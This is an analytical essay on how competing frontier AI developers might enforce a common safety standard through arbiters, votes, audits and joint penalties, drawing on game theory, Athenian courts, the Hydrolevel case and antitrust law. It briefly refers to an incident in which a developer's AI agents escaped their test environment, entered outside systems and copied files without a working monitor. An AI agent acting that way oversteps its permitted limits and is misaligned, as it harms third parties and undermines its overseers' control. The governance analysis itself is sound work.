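A supermajority vote can serve as the arbiter, without a separate court, if the members agree to treat its result as final. They must first decide who may vote, how many votes are needed to find a breach, and what happens if the vote falls short. A failed vote could either clear X or leave the question without a ruling, and A would be free to organise a penalty only in the second case.

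The result can also depend on the wording of the question. Suppose X breached the standard only if it had a duty to run a monitor during the test and failed to run one that worked. Suppose also that three of the four rivals must agree.

| Rival | X had a duty to run a monitor | X had no working monitor | X breached the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
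| D | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in favour | 3 | 3 | 2 |

X is in breach if the rivals vote on the two points separately, since both pass, but not if they vote only on the conclusion, which fails. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. None of the four has reasoned badly, and changing the voting threshold would not remove the general problem. The members need a fixed procedure and somebody to apply it when they disagree about which question they are deciding.

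A vote without reasons also gives developers little guidance for the next case. X would learn that two rivals thought it had breached the standard, but other developers would not know whether to buy a monitor. They would have more guidance if the members voted on written reasons.

### Several arbiters that recognise each other

The developers could instead choose among several arbiters, each of which agrees to honour the others' rulings. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that competition may help, because when parties can choose between classifying institutions, as they could in medieval Europe, each institution has a reason to be clear in order to attract them. A bad arbiter would also do less damage if developers could take their next case elsewhere.

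Without mutual recognition of penalties, an offender can move elsewhere. A medieval trader could join a small fair just long enough to cheat somebody profitably, then return to Champagne with his rights there intact. Milgrom and colleagues think this helped the largest fair stay dominant, although they concede that their model does not explain how news of a dishonest trader passed from one trading centre to another.

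Developers that recognise more than one arbiter need a rule for conflicting rulings. If two arbiters each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32 per cent of cases. If a complainant who loses before one can try the other, and any finding of breach counts, developers would penalise 96 per cent of real breaches but also 36 per cent of innocent developers who are accused. Letting the first ruling stand would prevent this, but both sides would then race to the arbiter they expected to favour them. Assigning cases at random would remove the reason to race.

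Such a rule would give each case one final answer without requiring one supreme body. Developers might still get different answers to similar questions, depending on which arbiter heard their case. That would make the standard harder to predict, though less so if arbiters treated each other's reasons as guidance.

### Reports among the rivals

In another branch of game theory, the players report to each other instead of relying on a judge. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Olivier Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, 1998) study players who each receive private, unreliable signals of what the others have done. The players announce their signals publicly, which gives them a shared history on which to base rewards and penalties. Under suitable conditions, patient players can then sustain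 almost any level of cooperation.

The difficulty is getting players to report honestly. Kandori and Matsushima arrange future rewards so that no player's report affects its own payoff. The method generally needs at least three players, so that profits can shift between two of them based on a third player's report. Compte has players withhold their reports and release them together after many rounds, which reduces the waste from penalties based on faulty signals.

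Five developers could exchange reports easily because they already know who their rivals are. Milgrom and colleagues observed that a merchant in a large trading community, by contrast, would have had to identify and track down his partner's previous partners, and that a judge's central record saved him the trouble.

But A's report on X does affect A, because A may win customers if a penalty slows X down. The rivals could base X's penalty only on reports from companies that do not compete with X, if they could find any that know enough. Delayed reports would also work better for slow, repeated conduct than for an escape that requires a response within days.

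The reports can replace a judge in finding facts, but not in interpreting rules. In these models, each player's strategy specifies what to do after every possible set of announcements, so the players never have to argue about what an announcement means. Even if A and C both reported truthfully that X had tested its network limits and had run no monitor, they would still need to know whether that was a breach.

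### Norms learned from public penalties

Developers might learn what counts as a breach by watching which conduct their peers penalise. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea with simulated agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. The agents learned separately, but each could see every penalty imposed. Each agent used those penalties to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and received an extra reward for punishing in line with the group. The agents developed shared norms without a judge.

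The agents received an extra reward for punishing with the group, so the experiment did not test whether self-interest alone would have led them to do so. They could also converge on a norm because others were already enforcing it, even if another norm would have been more useful.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by Raphael Köster and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the simulation determined who had broken a taboo. Agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. They were rewarded for punishing agents that had broken a taboo and penalized for punishing agents that had not. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when the group had a taboo against it, and better still when the group also had a taboo against a harmless berry, because the second taboo gave them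 more practice in enforcement.

Simulated agents can learn from thousands of penalties, but serious breaches by frontier developers may lead to only a few a year. Each penalty would also be consistent with several possible rules. If rivals had penalised OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach without giving reasons, other developers could have concluded that agents must never enter outside systems, that monitors must always run, or that a test must stop after the first alarm. A developer that guessed wrong could breach the real rule while trying to follow it.

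Newer work has returned to institutions. In *Normative Modules* (2024), Atrisha Sarkar and colleagues, including Hadfield, placed agents built on language models in an environment with several institutions that classified behaviour. The agents had to learn from their peers which institution the group treated as authoritative. Agents with this ability coordinated their penalties better and cooperated more stably than agents without it. The group's conduct determined which institution had authority, but the agents still benefited from having one source of classifications. Learning from penalties may therefore help a group choose an arbiter, not only manage without one.

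### Final verdicts in Athens

Ancient Athens managed without a supreme court or professional judges. Citizens drawn by lot served on juries that usually had at least 201 members in private cases and 501 in public ones. Jurors heard both sides, voted by secret ballot without discussion, and gave no reasons. No higher court could hear an appeal. The city had no public prosecutor for most offences, so ordinary citizens brought the cases. Somebody who won a private suit often had to collect the award himself.

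Athens was stable and prosperous for long periods, although it never developed the centralised legal institutions that scholars now associate with order and growth. In *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens* (2015), Federica Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue that its institutions worked because they created common knowledge of what the city would treat as wrong and gave citizens reasons to help enforce the rules.

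Athens had a final answer in each case but no permanent body to keep the answers consistent. Different juries could reach different verdicts on similar conduct, and no verdict bound later juries. But the juries were large, which made their verdicts more predictable. If 55 per cent of eligible citizens would have condemned an act, a random jury of 501 would have condemned it about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a random panel of five. The calculation treats jurors as independent and ignores the effect of a good speech, but it shows why a handful of developers voting among themselves could not match the predictability of Athenian juries. They would need a large panel, or a smaller one that wrote down its reasons and followed them in later cases.

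The historian Adriaan Lanni argues in *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens* (2006) that most juries weighed the whole dispute and the people involved instead of strictly applying general rules. If so, Athenians accepted considerable uncertainty about verdicts for the sake of judgements that suited the individual case. Whether or not Lanni is right, Athens is evidence that decentralised enforcement can work without a supreme court, though not that it can work without final verdicts, since every jury gave one.

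### Mistakes that spread

A final authority concentrates risk. In the earlier five-developer calculation, false sanctions became much more common when the developers followed one body that was right 80 per cent of the time. A mistaken interpretation of the standard can do more damage than a mistaken verdict, because every developer may organise its tests around that interpretation.

One appeal would reduce this risk without weakening deterrence much. Suppose a finding of breach stands only if a second panel, as accurate as the first and independent of it, agrees. The share of innocent developers penalised falls from 20 to 4 per cent, and the share of real breaches penalised falls from 80 to 64 per cent. The gap remains 60 percentage points, so the same size of penalty would still deter a breach, ignoring the effect of delay. The gain would be smaller if the second panel relied on the same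 misleading report as the first.

The members can also limit what they treat as final. A ruling could settle the case of X permanently but leave them free to change the rule for future tests. Hart's distinction allows this, because members can accept a decision without thinking it correct.

Appeals help less against a captured arbiter, since whoever bought the first panel may also buy the second. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to report an honest trader as a cheat unless he pays a bribe. In their equilibrium, traders refuse because anyone who pays once can expect further demands, so the judge gains nothing from the threat and loses his fee. But a trader who plans to cheat and leave does not care about further demands. When the fee is 0.33 and the discount factor 0.9, the protection holds only if cheating earns no more than about 6.4. Cheating earned 7 in the earlier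 example, so the protection would have failed there even though the judge's rulings deterred cheating. They expected it to be even harder to prevent bribes from a trader who wants the judge to hide an unpaid judgment.

### Rulings that developers ignore

An authority without the power to punish depends on the developers to enforce its rulings. If C and D both ignore a ruling against X, the penalty fails, even if the ruling is formally final.

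A and B would at least know that C and D had withdrawn their support, so they could renegotiate the standard or stop spending money on it. Adopting the law merchant's rule would add a direct penalty, since a developer that ignored rulings would lose the right to complain about others.

Relying on volunteers to enforce its rules may also restrain the authority. Hadfield and Weingast raise the hypothesis that a body with its own means of coercion has less reason to keep its rules general, open and stable, because it can enforce them without anyone's consent. Any such restraint would protect only the parties whose help the authority needs.

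### Penalties that no ruling supports

A final ruling may also have to stop penalties that it did not authorise. Suppose rulings are always correct, a breach saves X $12 million, and three rivals take $15 million from X after a ruling of breach. X does better by complying. Now suppose A distrusts X so much that it will suspend their joint project even if the ruling clears X, and that the suspension costs X $5 million. Complying then costs X $17 million, including the $12 million it could have saved, while breaching still costs it $15 million. X does $2 million better by breaching, even though every ruling is correct and every authorised penalty is effective.

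A ban on such penalties would restrict choices companies normally make for themselves. A might have good reason to keep X's agents off its servers after they had escaped once, whatever a panel concluded about X's precautions. The standard could allow measures that protect A's own systems and forbid those meant to punish X. It could also require A to announce that it was not acting under the standard, so that B, C and D did not mistake its decision for a response to a breach. The announcement would not recover the $5 million X had lost.

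Developers would disagree about whether some actions were protection or punishment. A might describe the suspension as a security measure, and X might call it retaliation. If the same arbiter settled that dispute, it would be ruling on the conduct of the developers that impose penalties as well as the one accused of a breach. The developers that impose penalties would have to accept this before the first case began.

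## What would make the authority impartial when the punishers are competitors?

If developer X's rivals choose, pay or staff the body that rules on its conduct, their commercial interests can bias the ruling for or against X. A rival that could win X's customers has a reason to accuse X falsely. But if that rival runs tests much like X's, it also has a reason to excuse X even if X was careless, because a strict ruling would make a later penalty against the rival more likely.

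### When rivals accuse and when they excuse

Suppose one rival's vote decides the case. A finding of breach brings it a gain G from X's lost customers and costs it $2 million to join the penalty. The finding also sets a precedent, which raises by h the rival's own chance of suffering a $15 million penalty in each later year. In millions of dollars, the rival profits from a finding of breach if

G − 2 > h × 15 × δ / (1 − δ)

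The table applies this to three rivals, using invented figures. The last two columns show what a finding of breach is worth, on net, to a patient rival and to one that expects the race to end soon.

| Rival | Gain from X's lost customers | Added yearly chance of a penalty | Net value at δ = 0.9 | Net value at δ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells to X's customers and rarely runs such tests | $6 million | 1 percentage point | +$2.65 million | +$3.61 million |
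| B sells to X's customers and often runs such tests | $6 million | 5 percentage points | −$2.75 million | +$2.07 million |
| C sells to other customers and rarely runs such tests | $1 million | 1 percentage point | −$2.35 million | −$1.39 million |

These figures don't depend on whether X breached the standard. Patient developers with similar practices will tend to excuse each other, as B does at δ = 0.9. If B expects the race to end soon, it cares less about precedents and would rather have X's customers now. The comparison leaves out the safety benefits of enforcement and the customers B might win when later penalties fall on others. Both would make a finding of breach more attractive to B.

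Established developers could also interpret the standard as prohibiting a method that only a newcomer uses. They would then gain customers at no risk to themselves, since h would be zero. The same group could therefore be lenient towards its own members and harsh towards an outsider.

There is some evidence of both distortions. In Fischer's experiment, players who could punish each other often punished cooperative players, even though they had no customers to win. Critics say FINRA, the body that US brokerages fund to regulate them, is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former enforcement chief who thought some large brokerages found an occasional fine cheaper than complying. It also cites a consultancy, SLCG, which found that at least 13 firms deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers, though FINRA gave the label to none in the first year. SLCG advises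 securities litigation firms, so it is not a neutral critic.

### Competitors that own and supply each other

Some of Anthropic's competitors also own part of it. Amazon would own 14.7 per cent after the stock-market listing and Google 13.7 per cent, according to a November 2026 filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control. Amazon also holds notes that, if all converted, would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* lists other technology companies that agreed to buy shares alongside the listing, including Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

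A rival is more lenient when it owns a stake in the accused developer. If A owned 13.7 per cent of X, X's $15 million loss would cost A about $2.1 million, reducing A's net gain from a finding of breach from $2.65 million to about $0.6 million. With a 23.8 per cent stake, A would lose money from the finding. The real sums are far larger. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Google's stake by about $1.8 billion, so a ruling that took 1 per cent off a $70 share would cost Google nearly $1.3 billion on paper.

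Supply contracts also tie developers to their competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it uses them. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google has also promised Anthropic five gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027, according to News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic might therefore hesitate to vote against Google, which might in turn hesitate to vote against a large customer. A chip maker that sells to every developer would have reason to oppose any penalty that slowed its customers' building plans.

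A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only votes and board seats would miss most of the financial interests competitors have in one another. Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer at Anthropic, but it has more than $100 billion at stake in the company's success.

### How a competitor used a safety code against a newcomer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what can happen when a competitor helps interpret a safety standard. The society (ASME) is a non-profit that writes technical codes, largely through volunteers from industry and government. Its codes were only advisory, but 46 US states had adopted the one for boilers. That code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

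McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a cutoff that had a brief delay, so surging water would not shut off a boiler needlessly. Early in 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, which had been an M&M customer for several years.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that it would get a negative answer. M&M sent it to ASME, where a staff member passed it to Hardin, as was routine. As chairman, Hardin could reply without consulting the subcommittee if he called the reply "unofficial", and he did. The conglomerate ITT controlled the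 insurance company Hardin worked for, and it bought M&M within the year.

Hardin's answer went out in April 1971 on ASME's stationery, signed by the staff member. The letter warned that a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. An appeals court later found this reasoning flawed because a cutoff placed high enough on the boiler could allow for the delay. M&M's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

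Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed away from Hydrolevel. After *The Wall Street Journal* covered the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover James's part in the original inquiry and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His part became public only in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

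M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME fought the case, but the Supreme Court upheld its liability by six votes to three because Hardin had appeared to speak with its authority. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it could protect itself by staying ignorant. The dissenters replied that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that damages on the scale of the original $7.5 million judgment would destroy many such organisations. The appeals court had already found that sum excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The majority also noted that the case did not involve an honest interpretation with reasonable safety grounds.

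M&M stood to gain a great deal from the ruling and risked nothing, because its own device had no time delay. An M&M executive later praised James for his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of M&M's products. The episode also shows that a biased authority needs little formal power to punish a competitor. ASME could not fine Hydrolevel or ban its device, but customers trusted ASME's name and imposed the penalty themselves.

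### Auditors whom the audited company cannot choose

A conflict of interest can also distort the evidence an authority uses to make its rulings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable.

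The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 rupees that the other factories reported paying.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again.
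- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms taking part.

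Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when it was only slightly over. More accurate reports changed a factory's behaviour mainly when a severe penalty was likely.

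The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### Elected and randomly chosen monitors

An authority without the power to punish also needs members to accept its decisions, and they may accept them more readily if they helped choose it. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied this with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives, who played a public goods game in groups. Some groups had no punishment. In the others, only a monitor could punish, and the players either elected the monitor or had one chosen at random.

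Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, gives a fuller account of the same experiment. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and they responded more strongly to an elected monitor than to one chosen at random. Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy, meaning that people feel more obliged to accept the decisions of someone they helped choose. In the cooperatives themselves, members who saw their managers as legitimate also cooperated more, although that link might have other causes.

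Grossman had the groups choose their monitor only once, to separate legitimacy from the desire for re-election. A panel that needed the developers' votes to stay in office would have a reason to go easy on them. The experiment therefore supports giving developers a say in who joins the panel, but not the power to renew appointments.

### Rules for independence and how each could fail

The safest funding would be a levy that developers agree on several years in advance and that doesn't depend on the authority's rulings. The authority should keep no part of any penalty. *Punishment*, a research review, cites an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing. But a flat fee gives an evaluator no reason to work hard, and developers could still threaten the budget whenever the levy came up for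 renewal. The Gujarat experiment did not test the effect of such threats, because the central fund used money raised for the study.

Developers and people outside the industry could each have a veto over candidates for the panel, and each panellist could serve one long term. The vetoes would keep out obvious partisans, but they might also favour candidates who have never taken a clear position. With only one term, panellists would not need to please anyone to be reappointed, but they might still be tempted to please a future employer. A two-year ban on working for a developer after leaving the panel would reduce that temptation, though it would also discourage candidates who hope to return to industry.

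Evaluators should get their cases by lottery, though a lottery would be weaker here than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can investigate a frontier developer, and X may already have worked with several of them. Repeat checks are also weaker when there are few cases. If the authority rechecks 20 per cent of reports, an evaluator that distorts two of them has a 64 per cent chance of escaping notice. For serious incidents, the authority should preferably recheck every report.

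People with an interest in a case must usually recuse themselves. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011) accepts interested parties on standards committees, provided that they disclose their interests and the committee is balanced. That may be enough for writing a standard, but when the panel rules on X, all four of its rivals have an interest, and nobody would be left if they all stepped aside. Developers' current employees should therefore not sit on the panel, although they could give evidence. The remaining panellists should disclose any shares, notes, consulting fees and job offers. X might still try to remove an unfriendly panellist by offering their university a research contract, so the authority would need to decide for itself when a tie was serious enough for recusal.

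Published reasons make a biased interpretation easier to detect. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes along with its answers, and issued corrections when a review found errors. If it had done so in 1971, Hydrolevel would not have had to learn about the letter from a former customer, and any engineer could have challenged Hardin's argument. The authority should also let X respond to a draft ruling before publication. However, the reasons in a cybersecurity case may reveal flaws that attackers could use, so some would have to stay secret. A panel can also write persuasive reasons for a decision it reached on other grounds.

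Access to evidence raises a similar conflict. The evaluators need to inspect X's logs and models directly and question its staff, because a summary by X could leave out whatever hurts its case. But giving rivals the same access would expose X's trade secrets. Without that access, C would have to spend $2 million because of findings it could not check. Each rival could name an outside expert to examine the evidence in confidence, though an expert might leak something or argue the rival's case.

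Appeals could be limited to a few grounds, such as an undisclosed interest, evidence the panel ignored, or a ruling on something the standard does not cover. The appeal panel would not reconsider whether X's precautions were reasonable, which would keep appeals short. These grounds would have been enough to overturn Hardin's letter, but James's part in it stayed hidden for almost four years, longer than any sensible deadline for an appeal. The deadline for an appeal over a concealed interest would have to run from the date the interest was discovered, so no ruling could be completely final.

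### Can an independent authority know enough?

Strict rules against conflicts of interest can exclude the people who understand the technology best. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI standards organisation, because he had once worked for Anthropic. That removed one possible source of bias, but a rule against appointing any former employee of a developer would exclude many people who have seen how a frontier developer contains its agents.

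*Do better monitoring institutions increase leadership quality in community organizations* models a related trade-off and assesses it with data from Ugandan farmer associations. In the model, closer monitoring makes leaders work harder but may discourage the ablest candidates from standing, so the group does best with a moderate level of monitoring. The trade-off appears only when able people can earn enough elsewhere, as AI researchers certainly can. An authority that made its staff sell their shares and turn down later jobs in the industry would probably have to pay them very well. The auditors in Gujarat also received nearly twice the usual fee.

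The authority could reduce the problem by separating technical work from judgement. Evaluators with recent industry experience could reconstruct what X's agents did. A panel of people from outside the industry, such as retired judges and accident investigators, could then decide whether X had taken reasonable steps. X and its rivals could each send experts to argue before the panel. Their bias would matter less because the panel would know whom each expert worked for. The panel would still need some technical staff of its own, or the company with the most engineers might mislead it.

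Developers' control over access is harder to fix than pay or staffing. Central funding and random assignment would not have widened METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach to include OpenAI's safeguards. The common standard would have to set the terms of access before any incident, listing the logs a developer must keep, the staff it must make available and the models that evaluators may run. It could also make refusing that access a breach in itself. Even a panel with little technical knowledge could tell whether X had handed over the logs.

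## What penalties could rivals impose, and would competition law allow them?

In the running example, A, B, C and D penalise developer X by suspending joint projects with it. They have other options, and the table lists seven, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | Who must act | What it costs them | If only some take part | After a false sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | The body that rules | Little beyond the investigation | Still works if customers trust that body | A correction may not win customers back |
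| Loss of certification | The certifier, and buyers who require a certificate | The certifier loses a fee, and buyers lose a supplier | Works if large buyers require the certificate | The certificate returns at once, but lost contracts may not |
| Exclusion from shared threat information | Every member that shares information | They lose X's reports | Fails if one member keeps X informed | Access returns, but X may have suffered an attack it could have stopped |
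| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Nothing at the time, but all members tie up money beforehand | Needs no further help from rivals | The holder repays it with interest |
| Higher insurance cost | Insurers | Possibly X's custom | Fails if another insurer charges less | Insurers can refund premiums |
| Withdrawal of cloud or model access | Cloud companies and rival developers | Lost sales, and perhaps damages for breaking a contract | Depends on whether X can switch supplier | Access returns, but lost customers may not |
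| Delayed release | X, or every company that could distribute its model | Distributors lose sales | Fails if X can release the model itself | Nobody can return the lost time |

Customers and investors decide for themselves how to respond to a published finding, so the rivals don't need to coordinate, but the effect is hard to predict. Hydrolevel lost its customers over a letter, but a developer whose product has no close substitute might lose very few. Losing a certificate has a more predictable effect if buyers have committed in advance to require one. If those buyers bring X $15 million of profit a year, losing them for a year costs X as much as three suspended projects.

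Cutting a careless developer off from shared threat information is a poor penalty because it would make that developer easier to attack, and a stolen model could harm people who had nothing to do with the breach of the standards. Just Security lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helps them share this information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models by harvesting the outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Members could instead withhold less urgent benefits from the careless developer, such as joint research, and keep passing on warnings.

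A deposit avoids most of the coordination problem. Each developer pays, say, $15 million to an independent holder when it joins, and loses the money if a ruling goes against it. A, B, C and D then have nothing to decide after a breach, so none can free ride. If the money would have earned 10 percentage points more a year in the business than with the holder, the deposit costs each member $1.5 million a year. Its size should depend on how accurate the rulings are. On the earlier figures, $15 million would deter a breach like X's under a majority ruling of five developers, but not under a single ruling that is 80 per cent accurate. The rivals should not receive the forfeited money, because that would reward them for finding a breach. It could go to the outside company whose files X's agents copied.

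A deposit also caps the penalty. If a breach saved X $100 million, X would still be $85 million better off after losing its $15 million deposit. A deposit large enough to deter every possible breach might keep small developers out.

Insurers might raise X's premiums without any agreement among its rivals, because a ruling against X is evidence that it is a worse risk. But a rich developer could go without insurance unless its customers or the law required it. Withdrawing cloud access would hurt some developers much more than others. Anthropic earned nearly half its revenue in early 2026 through other companies' clouds, while Google has its own. Delay can reduce danger directly if X uses the time to repair its precautions, but in a fast race, losing three months may hurt X more than any other penalty.

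### Starting with small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for starting with small penalties in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water, some for centuries. Those that lasted commonly used graduated sanctions, which are penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught somebody taking wood or grass out of season could demand cash and sake, while the worst offenders risked ostracism.

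Ostrom thought most people would follow the rules as long as they believed others did. A small penalty showed the offender that somebody had noticed and reassured everyone else that the guards were doing their job. A heavy fine on a usually reliable farmer who took extra water in a desperate season might only make him resentful.

Rival developers have further reasons to start with a mild penalty. It does less damage if the ruling is wrong, and it is easier to organise, which matters most in the first case because that one is the hardest.

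Penalties that start low and rise with each offence are riskier for AI than for Ostrom's villages, which could usually survive a first offence. Suppose each breach saves a developer $12 million, and the penalties are $2 million for the first offence, $8 million for the second and $20 million for the third. The first two breaches leave the developer $14 million better off. If each breach independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five developers each commit two, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 per cent.

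Developers could instead base the penalty on how dangerous the conduct was, regardless of whether it was a first offence. A late report might bring a warning, while running a dangerous test without a monitor would bring the full penalty. The standard could also require the test to stop immediately, before anyone had judged who was at fault. But a heavy first penalty does more harm if it is imposed by mistake, so it should require stronger proof. And no penalty from rivals would deter a developer that expected to win the race through one breach.

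### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over the coding tool Cursor shows how hard it can be to separate a company's concern about misuse from its commercial interests. Cursor lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would not give Cursor any future models and proposed to end Cursor's access to existing ones on 12 November.

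OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also cited a "new level of accountability" for the use of its upcoming model, Astra. Its contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

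OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended Cursor's access in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The agreement kept OpenAI's models in the tool, by then called Grok Build, and gave more developers access to Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch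 that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing capacity. The threat may have won OpenAI the protections it wanted, or the two companies may have found the business too valuable to lose.

OpenAI alone decided to cut off Cursor, its own customer, and US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The decision would have looked very different legally if Anthropic and Google had also cut off Cursor, citing OpenAI's reasons, because all three companies sell coding tools that compete with it. Nobody had ruled that SpaceX breached a safety standard, and most of OpenAI's complaint concerned contracts.

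A ruling that can be separated from commercial motives would name the rule and the conduct that broke it, using evidence from people who don't sell competing products. It would apply equally to an offender that competed with nobody. It would also state what the offender must do to end the penalty, so that the offender would not have to offer its rivals a better deal to regain access.

### How US courts treat joint penalties

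Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effects on competition. But they condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, "per se", without considering any justification. They have often treated group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, the same way.

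*Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) is an awkward precedent for AI developers. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, the Guild's dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals with an appeal stage to decide which dresses were copies, and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Guild, objecting among other things to its "extra-judicial tribunals for determination and punishment of violations". The Guild could not defend the boycott by showing that it was reasonable or that the copying was illegal.

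In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas securities firms, without giving the firms a hearing or a reason. The Supreme Court would normally have condemned such a boycott automatically. But a federal statute required the Exchange to regulate its members, so the Court was willing to excuse penalties that this duty made necessary. It did not excuse this one, because without a hearing nobody could check whether the Exchange was carrying out its duty.

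In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal, since the cooperative did not need to hold one to qualify for a statutory exception. A court should condemn such an expulsion automatically only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something businesses need to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies.

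In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code, which many governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were only trying to influence governments, but the US Supreme Court upheld their liability. It accepted that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgement and the process prevents interested companies from biasing the result.

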